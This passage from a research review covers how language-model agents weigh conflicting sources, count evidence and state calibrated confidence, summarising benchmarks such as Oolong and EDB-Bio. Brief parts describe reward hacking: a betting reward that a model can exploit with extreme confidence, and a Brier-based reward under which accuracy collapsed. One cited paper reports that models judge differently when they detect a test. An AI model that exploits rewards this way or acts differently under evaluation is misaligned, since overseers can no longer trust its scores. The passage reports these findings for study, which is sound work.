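*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) has newer results and comes closer to a poll of documents. Its synthetic half joins short texts, such as phone messages, headlines and film reviews, into one long input. A model might have to count the spam messages or identify the most common category. A count that is off by k earns 0.75ᵏ points, so one that is off by two still earns 0.56.

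Bertsch and colleagues also tested the models with the correct category of every item provided. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points across four models, so most of the errors came from finding the relevant items and adding them up. Classifying sources' positions more accurately would not fix those errors.

Some low scores reflect missing answers. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 percent of questions and got 52.8 percent of those right, whereas the older GPT-5 attempted 83 percent and got 44.5 percent right. On 64 percent of questions at that length, Gemini 2.5 Pro used its whole allowance for reasoning and returned nothing.

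Other researchers have since run newer models on Oolong, or let models use programs instead of reading everything at once. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 30 questions at each length. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 examples, with and without mini-swe-agent, software that lets a model work on files and run code. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) had a model write a script that handed the entries to many separate agents and combined their results.

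| Model | Method | Tokens of input | Oolong score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reads everything | 8,000 → 128,000 | 90.9 → 62.4 | Bertsch and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Reads everything | 8,000 → 128,000 | 85.6 → 46.4 | Bertsch and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Reads everything | 10,000 → 320,000 | 71.8 → 47.9 | Sandlund |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reads everything | 128,000 | 64 | Pham and colleagues |
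| GPT-5.6 Sol | Works on files with code | 128,000 | 86 | Pham and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Script and separate agents | 1,000 to 4 million | 81.4 | Lumer and Paul |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Script and separate agents | 1,000 to 4 million | 89.8 | Lumer and Paul |

The studies use different questions, so small differences between their scores mean little. Within the study by Pham and colleagues, though, code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 22 points and cut the cost per question from 69 to 22 cents. Lumer and Paul compare their 81.4 percent with 59.2 percent for GPT-5 with the full text in its input. Part of that gain must come from length alone, because nearly a third of the test inputs were longer than GPT-5's limit, which *Recursive Language Models* (2025) puts at 272,000 tokens. Numerical answers remained a weak point even with the script, at 69.3 percent.

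An input of 8,000 tokens holds more than a hundred messages from the spam collection, at about 57 tokens each. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9 at that length, which suggests that it can easily count ten sorted documents and that counting becomes difficult with hundreds or thousands of items.

Access to tools alone isn't enough. In another of Pham and colleagues' tasks, a model must find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict facts in the others. GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact set in 44 percent of cases by reading the memos directly. With mini-swe-agent, which provides files and code, it collected the facts in a table, checked them with a script and succeeded every time. With OpenCode, which also provides files and code, it often reread the memos or sent overlapping batches of them to other model calls, and succeeded in 10 percent of cases.

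### Removing copies, tracing claims and shuffling

Naphade recommends removing duplicates and randomising the order of documents, but tests neither. Word-for-word copies are easy to remove because software can look for long runs of identical text. Finding paraphrases requires comparing meaning, and independent studies with the same finding also have similar meanings, so software can mistake them for duplicates and discard real evidence.

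Both kinds of mistake can cause large errors in the probability. If the software misses one copy of the press release, the count is five to three and the probability is 84 percent instead of 70. If it removes all the copies but also merges two independent sources in favour, the count is three to three and the probability falls to 50 percent.

Tracing each claim to its origin is a more direct way to find repeated evidence than measuring how similar the pages are. An agent can check links and publication dates, and look for a quotation or unusual figure that appears in several articles. It also has to work out what the sources are independent evidence of. Two reporters who interview the same researcher may write quite different articles that both rest on one trial.

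Shared origins are common enough to make tracing them worthwhile, since Zhao and colleagues found that a third of Yuanbao's correct answers rested on too few independent origins. But tracing takes extra searches, and agents tend to stop early. An agent that can't determine whether sources share an origin should give a range. Under the example's assumptions, the range runs from 70 percent if the four pages share one origin to 97 percent if they don't.

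Shuffling the documents does not correct for repetition. A random order gives the press release a 40 percent chance of coming first among the ten documents, compared with 14 percent among the seven that remain after removing copies, so an agent should remove copies before it shuffles. A single shuffle also only randomises which document benefits from coming first, so the software would have to run the model on several orders and average the answers. That may not be worthwhile for supplied documents, where Naphade's order effect was only 3.5 percent.

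*TriShieldRAG* favours RobustRAG, an existing method that gets an answer from each document in isolation and then combines the answers. This way, one corrupted page can't influence how the model reads the others. But four copies of a page would still count as four votes unless the duplicates were removed first.

The counting results suggest giving the counting to a short program instead of the model. The model could fill in a table with one row per document, recording the document's position and the origin of its claim, and the program could count the distinct origins on each side. Any origin that the model recorded wrongly could still make the count wrong.

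## Weighing sources by quality

If the four press-release pages count as one source and all sources are equally reliable, the ten documents give a 70 percent probability that the treatment works. But the large trial, one of the three sources against the treatment, is probably more reliable than a news story.

### What the large trial is worth

Suppose the trial gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and the other six sources 70 percent. An ordinary source still multiplies or divides the odds by 7/3, but the trial divides them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Starting from even odds, four sources for yes, two ordinary sources for no and the trial give:

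odds that the treatment works = (7/3)⁴ ÷ (7/3)² ÷ 9 = 49/81

This is a probability of 49/130, or about 38 percent, so the answer changes from "probably works" to "probably doesn't".

In this calculation, a source's weight is proportional to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its reliability. The trial therefore counts as much as 2.6 ordinary sources. A source that is right half the time has zero weight, so adding more such sources doesn't change the result.

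The verdict depends heavily on how reliable the trial is, which nobody knows exactly. If the trial were right 80 percent of the time instead of 90, the probability would be 58 percent. It crosses 50 percent when the trial's reliability is about 84 percent. A counting mistake can also undo a correct judgement of quality. An agent that gave the trial its full weight but counted all four press-release pages separately would arrive at 88 percent.

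An agent has to estimate each source's reliability from what it can see, such as how the source describes its evidence and who published it.

### Relevance outweighed credibility

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) was an early test of what makes a model's answer follow one source over another. The researchers paired contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with conflicting web pages from Google. They measured each page's win rate, meaning how often the model's answer followed that page over one on the other side. To find out why some pages won more often, they compared the pages' features and edited some pages to see whether the result changed. Several features, such as whether a text cites scientific references, came from research on how people judge credibility.

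Relevance to the question mattered much more than style. A page's win rate rose substantially when the researchers added a first line saying that the text was about the question, though this added no evidence. References, extra information and a confident tone mostly made no difference or slightly lowered the win rate. Among the ten documents, a blog post with the user's question in its title could therefore beat a trial report that uses different wording.

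Wan and colleagues studied what a page says but not who says it, which later researchers examined. Other researchers held relevance constant and found that models respond strongly to at least one sign of quality, a description of the method.

### An analyst against three colleagues

In a June 2026 experiment, six models each gave their best estimate of a quantity after reading an office chat in which four sources gave different figures for it. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. The experiment had three versions. In the venture-capital version, a partner, a bank, a customer and an analyst disagreed about the share of customers a software company keeps. The other two were about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

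The researchers varied how the analyst presented the same figure. In the simplest version, the analyst said only that their model gave 75 percent. In other versions, the analyst described a suitable method, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. In the last two, the analyst described a method that didn't fit the task, with or without a statistic.

The impossible statistics differed from the valid ones by as few as two characters. In the venture-capital chat, the analyst had data on 2,400 accounts and gave a confidence interval (the range likely to contain the true figure) of 74.97 to 75.03 percent. An interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts. In the marketing chat, the analyst compared 14 regions, half of which saw the advertisements, and reported a p-value of 0.00003. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven regions from 14, so the smallest p-value this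 design can produce is about 0.0003. In the public-health chat, the correlation was 0.97, but measurements that noisy could show a correlation of at most about 0.75.

To measure how far the analyst pulled the answer, the researchers calculated a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (model's estimate − c) / (a − c)

Here a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other three. The index is 0 if the model's estimate equals c and 1 if it equals a. Suppose the partner, bank and customer say 85, 82 and 80 percent, so c is about 82, and the analyst says 49. With an index of 0.67, the model's estimate is 82 + 0.67 × (49 − 82), or about 60 percent. If the model weighted all four sources equally, its estimate would be 74 percent and the index would be 0.25.

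When the analyst stood alone, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 over the bare figure, ranging from 0.24 for Qwen to 0.67 for OLMo. In the example above, 0.445 corresponds to about 15 percentage points. Some increase is reasonable, since an analysis of 2,400 accounts should count for more than a partner's hunch. But impossible statistics had about 74 percent of the added influence of valid ones.

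The experiment's results differ among the three chats, and those differences are not visible in this average. The table shows a different measure from the experiment, the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, averaged over the six models. With equal weighting, that share would be 25 percent.

| What the analyst provided | Venture capital | Marketing | Public health |
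|---|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Suitable method, no statistics | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |
| Unsuitable method (two versions) | 29% and 31% | 37% and 41% | 47% and 50% |

In the venture-capital chat, where the flaw is visible from the numbers alone, all six models gave the analyst less influence when the statistics were impossible. Sonnet 4.5 cut the analyst's share from 66 to 44 percent. In the public-health chat, all six gave the analyst more influence. A correlation of 0.97 would be better evidence than 0.71 if it were genuine, and the models apparently treated it as genuine. So the models discount some bad statistics, but a fabricator who knows the field can gain influence by inventing better ones.

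Lack of ability doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers showed the models only the analyst's claim and asked them to review it, the models often found the flaw. Opus 4.5 calculated that the interval was roughly 50 times too narrow. In the chat, it called the same interval "extraordinarily narrow", but then described the analyst's figure as the most methodologically rigorous and answered 75 percent. Because the review request encouraged criticism, and all six models also criticised every valid claim, the researchers counted a flaw as found only if the model named the right one.

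The experiment can't show how much less weight the models should have given the analyst. There was no true figure, and an impossible interval might be a typo in an otherwise sound analysis. The models may have reasoned this way, since Qwen suggested a reporting error in one reply and then assumed the number was correct.

Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only about 0.02. This is less alarming than it sounds because some of the disclosures were weak. One said that the analyst had presented the same model at a conference, which reads more like a credential than a conflict.

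The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could detect these flaws from the internal activity of two models, Qwen and OLMo. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen, the classifier scored 0.83 at telling whether the analyst's method suited the task, even in a chat on a subject the classifier had not trained on, and 0.52 at telling whether the statistics were possible. The scores for OLMo were 0.92 and 0.56. These results fit the models' behaviour, though there might still be a signal that these tools can't detect. Across OLMo's published training stages, later training made the model better at discounting unsuitable methods but hardly changed its response to impossible statistics.

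### Government agencies, newspapers and strangers

A document's publisher is another clue to its quality. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, building or event. They first measured the probability each model gave to the two answers when no sources were named, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the probabilities changed.

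All 13 models shifted towards a table that named its source and away from one that didn't. Eleven of them preferred government agencies and newspapers to social media users and named individuals, and agencies ranked first overall. Every model also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Because the facts and sources were fictional, these results show which types of source the models favour but can't show whether those types are more reliable.

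Repetition overturned the ranking. All the models favoured a social media user's table over a government agency's when the user's table appeared twice and the agency's once, even though the same user was named both times. The shift averaged 30 percentage points. It was similar, at 34 points, when two different users each had a table, but only 6 points when both users were listed above a single table. The models evidently responded more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it. An agent that ranks the large trial above a press release could therefore still follow the press release if it appears four times. Step-by-step reasoning, which the test did not allow, might reduce the effect.

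Models also prefer some real sources over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, asking which had the higher journalistic standards. It did the same for research papers and products. The larger models had stronger preferences and mostly agreed on which sources ranked high. The preferences also depended on the subject. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for papers on health and 19 percent for papers on computer vision.

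Khan and colleagues tested models on real news using 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that publishes a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article about each event. Models that could see the outlets' names mostly chose left-leaning and centrist articles. When the researchers swapped the names, many of the choices changed with them, and models chose right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The apparent preference for left-leaning content is therefore partly a preference for particular outlets.

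### When the agent does the searching

The models in those two studies are mostly small or old, and they didn't search. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. The agents wrote their own queries and chose from up to ten results. To separate preference from quality, the researchers compared items that met the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position, so the order of results can't explain the agents' choices.

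Every agent preferred some websites and avoided others, and the agents mostly agreed on which. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the agent tended to avoid, agents chose the worse item a median of 68 percent of the time. They chose it 2 percent of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19 percent when the agent had no clear preference between the sites. These figures cover only cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two items, and real items that meet the same requirements can still differ in other ways.

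Swapping the source labels removes that last problem. When Song and colleagues kept the text of two research papers fixed and swapped the websites listed as their sources, agents chose a paper 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it was listed under the preferred website. For products, the difference was 19 to 65 points. Song and colleagues did not test whether a paper's website affects how much an agent believes it. But if an agent passes over a paper because of its website, it will also leave that paper out when it estimates consensus.

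### Are the preferred sources more reliable?

A preference for certain publishers can be reasonable. Someone who knows only that a claim comes from a careful newspaper has a reason to give it more weight. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) uses the term "Platonic" for the opposite view, that a model should judge an argument only on its logic and evidence and treat the source as a distraction. Models fall back on this approach when they detect a test, according to the paper, so some experiments may understate how much a source's identity affects their judgments in ordinary use.

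Models' ratings of well-known outlets roughly follow those of professional raters. The Living Library's *The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs* describes a comparison of six models with volunteers and with two services that rate news sites, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The models' ratings broadly matched the experts', but they relied on different criteria, differed systematically by political leaning and tended to mistake well-formed language for reliability. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that ratings by models that process both images and text correlated with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, though the models made some clear errors. The study covered only eight outlets, and the researchers caution that Media Bias/Fact Check is contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

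Obscure sources are harder to judge. *MEDIAREF* (2026) had models write background checks on news outlets, using stored web pages and the models' own knowledge. For local newspapers, the models often produced bland descriptions that said little about credibility, probably because few people have investigated these outlets. A local paper may still be the best source on a local question, and an agent that treats a lack of information about it as a bad sign would give it too little weight.

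Models also handle stated credentials inconsistently. Khan and colleagues replaced sources' names with facts about them, such as follower count or age. The models consistently favoured journals with higher citation scores, but they often ranked an outlet differently depending on whether its description gave its age or the equivalent founding year. The models also recognised sources unevenly. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time under its full name and 53 percent under its account name on X.

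Song and colleagues showed how such a preference can arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop. In 80 percent of the training pairs, the better product came from one shop. When later offered two equally good products, the models chose that shop's product 70 to 75 percent of the time. After training in which each shop had the better product half the time, they chose that shop's product about 50 percent of the time.

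This is a sensible rule for breaking ties if the shop sells better products. It becomes harmful when it overrides visible evidence, as it did in the 68 percent of cases above. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found the opposite failure, in which models give too little weight to the source. It gives models passages from websites of very different standing, including a fan-fiction site, and measures whether they disregard the untrustworthy ones. None did so consistently, and the best commercial model erred up to 70 percent of the time. Models that reason before answering did better, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

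### Asking for source criticism

General instructions to examine sources have had disappointing results. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, the models' choices barely changed, and some models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets more than before. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition but usually did not restore the original ranking of sources.

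Song and colleagues compared a general instruction with a specific one on requests that set a price limit when the product pages gave no price. Telling five models that a shop's web address has no relation to its prices changed the preferred shop's share by at most about one percentage point. Telling them that the other shop is usually cheap lowered it by 7 to 23 points. The specific instruction works by replacing one assumption with another that could be just as wrong. Adding the same price to both pages lowered the share by 3 to 28 points, so an agent that looked up the missing fact would rely less on the shop's name. For a contested medical claim, the equivalent would be to read the trial report instead of trusting the journal's reputation.

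In the office-chat experiment, the researchers tried three instructions. One asked the model to evaluate all sources critically, and another asked it to check that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw they had planted, such as precision too high for the sample size. They concluded that even the checklist made the model sceptical of sources in general instead of helping it pick out the flawed ones.

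That conclusion may set up a false choice, because an instruction can produce both effects. Suppose a checklist lowered the index from 0.67 to 0.28 for an analyst with impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for one with valid statistics. The first analyst would lose more than half of their influence, while the second would lose about a quarter for no good reason. In the earlier example, where the other sources averaged 82 percent and the analyst said 49, the estimate would be about 73 percent with impossible statistics and 66 percent with valid ones. Without the checklist, both estimates would be about 60 percent. The checklist would therefore help to tell good evidence from bad, even though it would also reduce the influence of good evidence. Tests of such an instruction need to report its effect on sound sources as well as flawed ones.

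Since models often find a flaw when they review a claim by itself, a developer could have a model review each document separately before another call combines them. The reviewer would have to name a specific error, because these models also criticise sound claims. Ordinary software could check for some errors with less computation, such as whether a confidence interval is possible for the stated sample size. The office-chat experiment did not test either approach.

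Training is another option. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. When an unsourced table competed with one from a government agency, this training and a credibility instruction together cut the effect of repeating the unsourced table by 79.2 percent. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the agency. The training data included only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the effect carried over to new types of source, though only within the same simple format of two or three tables.

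### Learning reliability from a track record

An agent could also estimate a source's reliability from its record on other questions, but nobody has marked most of those answers right or wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) checks sources against one another instead. The researchers turned claims into yes-or-no questions, compared the sources' answers and refined their estimates of each source's reliability over several rounds. They tested the method on social media posts whose truth they had established from fact-checking sites.

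A simple method starts by giving every source equal weight and taking the majority answer to each question as correct. It scores each source by how often it matches the majority and gives the high scorers more weight. It then works out the answers again with the new weights and repeats the process until the scores stop changing much.

Suppose two sources are right 90 percent of the time and a third 60 percent, and their errors are independent. Each good source disagrees with the majority only when both of the others oppose it, which happens on 9 percent of questions. The first round therefore scores the good sources at 91 percent and the weak one at 67 percent. Both estimates are slightly too high, but they rank the sources correctly.

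Now suppose two more websites copy the weak source word for word. The three identical sites outvote the two good sources on every question, so they always match the majority. A good source matches them only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 58 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

| | True reliability | Estimate with the copies removed | Estimate with two copies included |
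|---|---|---|---|
| Each good source | 90% | 91% | 58% |
| The weak source | 60% | 67% | 100% |

Further rounds make this worse because they give even more weight to the sites that already win every vote. So the method needs the copies removed first, as the count of the ten documents did. Someone could exploit it by setting up several sites that agree with one another on hundreds of harmless questions, then publishing a false answer to the one that matters.

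Removing copies doesn't help if independent sources share a mistake. In 1985, this method would have marked down any journal that blamed ulcers on a bacterium, because most of the others blamed acid. The method also needs sources that have answered many of the same questions, so it suits news sites and encyclopedias better than a research team that has run one trial.

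## Turning mixed evidence into a probability

When the large trial gets its extra weight, the ten documents give a 38 percent probability that the treatment works. One outcome can't show whether that was a good estimate, because the treatment either works or doesn't. Researchers therefore collect many such estimates and compare them with what turned out to be true.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

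A forecaster is well calibrated if the claims it gives a 70 percent probability prove true about 70 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

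The Brier score reflects both properties:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − θᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability stated for claim i, and θᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25 on every claim. On a balanced test, where half of the claims are true, no other fixed answer scores better, so 0.25 is the baseline.

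A forecaster can rank claims perfectly and still give them inaccurate probabilities. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 30 and 20 percent to two treatments that work, and 10 and 5 percent to two that don't. Its AUROC is 1, but its Brier score is (0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.0025) / 4, or 0.286, because the first two probabilities are far too low. Changing the four probabilities to 90, 80, 20 and 10 percent would keep the same ranking and lower the score to 0.025. Conversely, if half the treatments in a test work, a forecaster that always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

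### Predicting withheld biology experiments

Igoe and colleagues measured both properties with EDB-Bio, the test in which models estimate how likely a withheld result is to support a hypothesis. It has 96,000 training questions and 6,000 test questions, split equally among three fields: how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits. Each question comes with up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some deliberately irrelevant.

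One question is whether the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a particular gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and raised it by a similar amount in skin cancer cells. A different drug had no clear effect in the stomach cells, and the other three results are unrelated. These six results don't justify much confidence either way, although the withheld experiment supported the hypothesis.

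The table includes Ibis0, a group of models the researchers trained for this task from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column shows the Brier score after a statistical correction to the stated probabilities.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
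| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but neither beat the constant forecast, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Both models scored significantly worse, with 95 percent confidence intervals entirely above 0.25, though Igoe and colleagues describe the scores only as not significantly better. Scores also varied widely by field. Opus scored 0.202 on genetic associations, which is better than the constant forecast, but 0.292 on the genes that cells need and 0.338 on drug effects.

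The main fault was that the stated probabilities were too low, which may be partly due to the test's design. In the original data, only about 9 percent of the drug measurements are significant, and the cells need the gene in only about 10 percent of gene and cell-line pairs. The researchers chose their questions so that half of the hypotheses were supported. Raising the base rate from 9 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by about ten, so a hypothesis with a 38 percent chance of being supported at the original rate would have about an 86 percent chance in the test. A model that correctly judged how rare positive results are in the laboratory would therefore look badly calibrated here. Consistent with this explanation, Opus did best on genetic associations, which come from a catalogue of positive findings.

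It probably isn't the whole explanation, though. When the researchers told the models to start from 50 percent, calibration improved only modestly and discrimination got worse.

### How far one result should move the estimate

A final probability mixes what a model believed beforehand with what it made of the evidence. To separate the two, Igoe and colleagues revealed the results one at a time and measured each change in belief as a weight of evidence:

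w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

The weight of evidence is measured in decibans. Moving from 50 to 80 percent raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, which is about 6 decibans. If the evidence justified only half that many decibans, the odds should have doubled to 2:1, or about 67 percent.

Decibans are convenient because you can add them instead of multiplying odds. Among the ten documents, each ordinary source is worth about 3.7 decibans and the large trial about 9.5. Two more ordinary sources support the treatment than oppose it, but the large trial opposes it, so the total is about −2.2 decibans, which corresponds to the same 38 percent probability as before.

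If a model weighs evidence correctly, a 6-deciban change in its belief should match a 6-deciban change in how often such hypotheses prove true. All seven models overreacted. Qwen3 without reasoning overreacted most, with updates about eight times the correct size. When it moved from 50 to 80 percent, it should have moved to about 54 percent. The version of Ibis0 that answers at once overreacted least, and the correct change was 89 percent of the one it made. Opus and Sol fell between these two.

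Some of this apparent overreaction is noise. Most of the models can give a slightly different probability each time they are asked the same question, and the method counts these random changes as reactions to evidence. But the Ibis0 classifier always gives the same number for the same input, and only 41 percent of its average change was justified.

A model can overreact to single results and still learn little from all of them together. After 16 results, Opus had moved an average of only 1.4 decibans towards the right answer, equivalent to going from 50 to 58 percent. On the question of which genes cells need, neither Opus nor Sol gave the right answer a detectably higher probability after 16 results than after none. Presumably many of their larger moves cancelled out.

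### Order, conflict and relevance

To test order, the researchers put one persuasive result in the first, fourth, seventh or tenth position among neutral ones. Position made no detectable difference for Sol. When the result came first, Opus gave it 0.27 decibans less weight and the classifier gave it 1.01 decibans more. Starting from a probability of 50 percent, those are differences of less than 2 percentage points for Opus and about 6 for the classifier. This fits what Xiao and Yu found when they supplied the documents instead of making agents search for them.

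In a more direct test of mixed evidence, the researchers reversed a supporting result to make an equally strong opposing one, then showed the model each alone and then both together. The effect of the pair should equal the sum of the separate effects. Sol missed that sum by 0.26 decibans, Opus by 1.55, and Qwen3 without reasoning by 7.54, which is enough to move an estimate from 50 to 85 percent. The classifier missed it by 4.16 despite having the best Brier score, so good forecasts on average don't guarantee that a model will combine two conflicting studies sensibly.

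The models also weighted evidence differently from biologists, who had ranked the evidence in each field by relevance before the test. For drug effects, the biologists put results for the same drug in other cells first and results for drugs with the same mechanism second. All the models gave too little weight to the second kind. The untrained models gave too much weight to broad summaries covering thousands of genes, and Opus gave these summaries more weight than specific measurements. For genetic associations, every model gave too much weight to findings about the same variant but a different trait. When judging which genes cells need, the models mostly followed the biologists' ranking.

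Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the expert ranking may be imperfect. The classifier forecast best but matched that ranking less closely than the version of Ibis0 that answers immediately. Either the classifier relied on useful signals that the biologists had ranked too low, or it forecast well for reasons that had little to do with relevance.

### Training, correction and prompting

The researchers trained Ibis0 with proper scoring rules, which reward a model for stating exactly what it believes. The Brier score is one. If a claim has a true chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is

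q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on p, so the model does best only by stating q. Two versions of Ibis0 learned from this penalty and state their probability in words, with or without reasoning first. The classifier learned from a different proper scoring rule and outputs a single number.

Training lowered the Brier score from 0.334 for the original model to 0.177 for the classifier. Reasoning helped before training but not afterwards. The version of Ibis0 that reasons first was the weakest of the three, with an AUROC slightly below those of Opus and Sol.

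Much of the gain in calibration doesn't require training. The correction in the table, called Platt scaling, fits two numbers to a model's past forecasts and their outcomes. One stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and the other shifts them up or down. This changed Opus's score from 0.277 to 0.200 and left its ranking almost unchanged. After the correction, Sol's calibration was about as good as that of the best trained models. The classifier still had a clear lead after every model was corrected, because it was better at telling true hypotheses from false ones, an ability that rescaling can't provide.

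Both remedies need questions with known answers. The researchers fitted the correction on half of the questions in each field and applied it to the other half. A search agent that answers medical questions could do the same only if someone had recorded its earlier forecasts and waited for the answers.

The benefits of training carried over only partly to new fields. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58 to 86 percent of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in discrimination. Its Brier scores in the new fields were 0.234, 0.254 and 0.299, so it clearly beat the constant forecast in only one. The remaining calibration gain may also be less impressive than it looks, because all three fields had the same even balance of true and false hypotheses. A model that had only learned to average about 50 percent would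 have seemed better calibrated in each.

Calibrated probabilities can also guide the search for evidence. Igoe and colleagues let models choose which experiment to reveal next. They also tested a program that used the classifier to calculate how much each result was likely to reduce uncertainty. The program's first choice gained about 2.5 times as much information as that of the best model that picked an experiment directly. But the same classifier measured the gain, which favours the program. When the researchers tracked how quickly belief in the right answer rose, the program was only slightly ahead of Opus. Still, a search agent could apply the same idea when deciding which document to open.

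### Confidence after a search

EDB-Bio supplies its evidence, but a search agent must also judge whether it has found enough. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether searching makes a model overconfident. They gave Qwen2.5-3B factual questions in three set-ups and compared its stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three. On one question set, its confidence in those wrong answers averaged 88 percent without search, 90 percent with a search tool and 95 percent after training to use the tool. Its overall accuracy rose from 15.5 to 43.1 percent over the same steps.

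A tool for running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, lowering confidence in wrong answers from 97 to 89 percent on one collection. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. This difference would also help explain why agents in the synthetic internet stayed confident after reading a false article. However, Xuan and colleagues tested small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

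*TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that search consistently helped with questions on economics and sport but was often useless or harmful for politics, science and technology. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence. All three gave figures above the agents' actual success rate, but the figures were useful for ranking.

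Calibration also depends on when a model is asked for its confidence. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models once after the last search, before they wrote an answer, and again afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 39 points before the answer and 52 points after it. Both gaps are very large, but confidence stated before the answer was better calibrated in all four models they compared. A developer could ask for confidence at that point without training the model.

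The researchers then trained models to improve both figures. Their reward works like a bet, in which the model gains its stated confidence if the answer is right and loses that amount if the answer is wrong. Across eight sets of factual questions, the average calibration gap for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.518 with ordinary training to 0.178, and the average Brier score fell from 0.497 to 0.220. Accuracy stayed at about 37 percent.

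Most of that improvement came from removing extreme overconfidence. Giving every answer a confidence of 37 percent would have produced a Brier score of about 0.23, nearly as good as the trained model's. Training also made the model better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, raising AUROC from 0.552 to 0.712. A standard correction that flattens the model's confidence had a calibration gap of 0.151, smaller than the trained model's, but its Brier score was 0.249 and its AUROC was 0.538. It evidently pushed confidence in almost every answer towards 50 percent.

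The bet is also not a proper scoring rule. If the model has a 60 percent chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.6c − 0.4c, or 0.2c, where c is the confidence it states. This grows with c, so the best policy is to state the highest confidence possible. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring differences above 90 percent and below 10 percent, but a model that fully exploited the reward would still avoid stating any confidence between those two levels.

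A proper scoring rule can cause a different problem when the model also chooses the answer. In one of Xuan and colleagues' tests, a reward based on the Brier score cut the calibration gap from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1 to 22.3 percent. That reward gives no penalty for a wrong answer with zero confidence, so a model can become well calibrated by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Their alternative, which always gives a right answer a higher reward than a wrong one, kept accuracy at 45.5 percent but reduced the gap only to 0.303.

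### Matching the confidence of expert bodies

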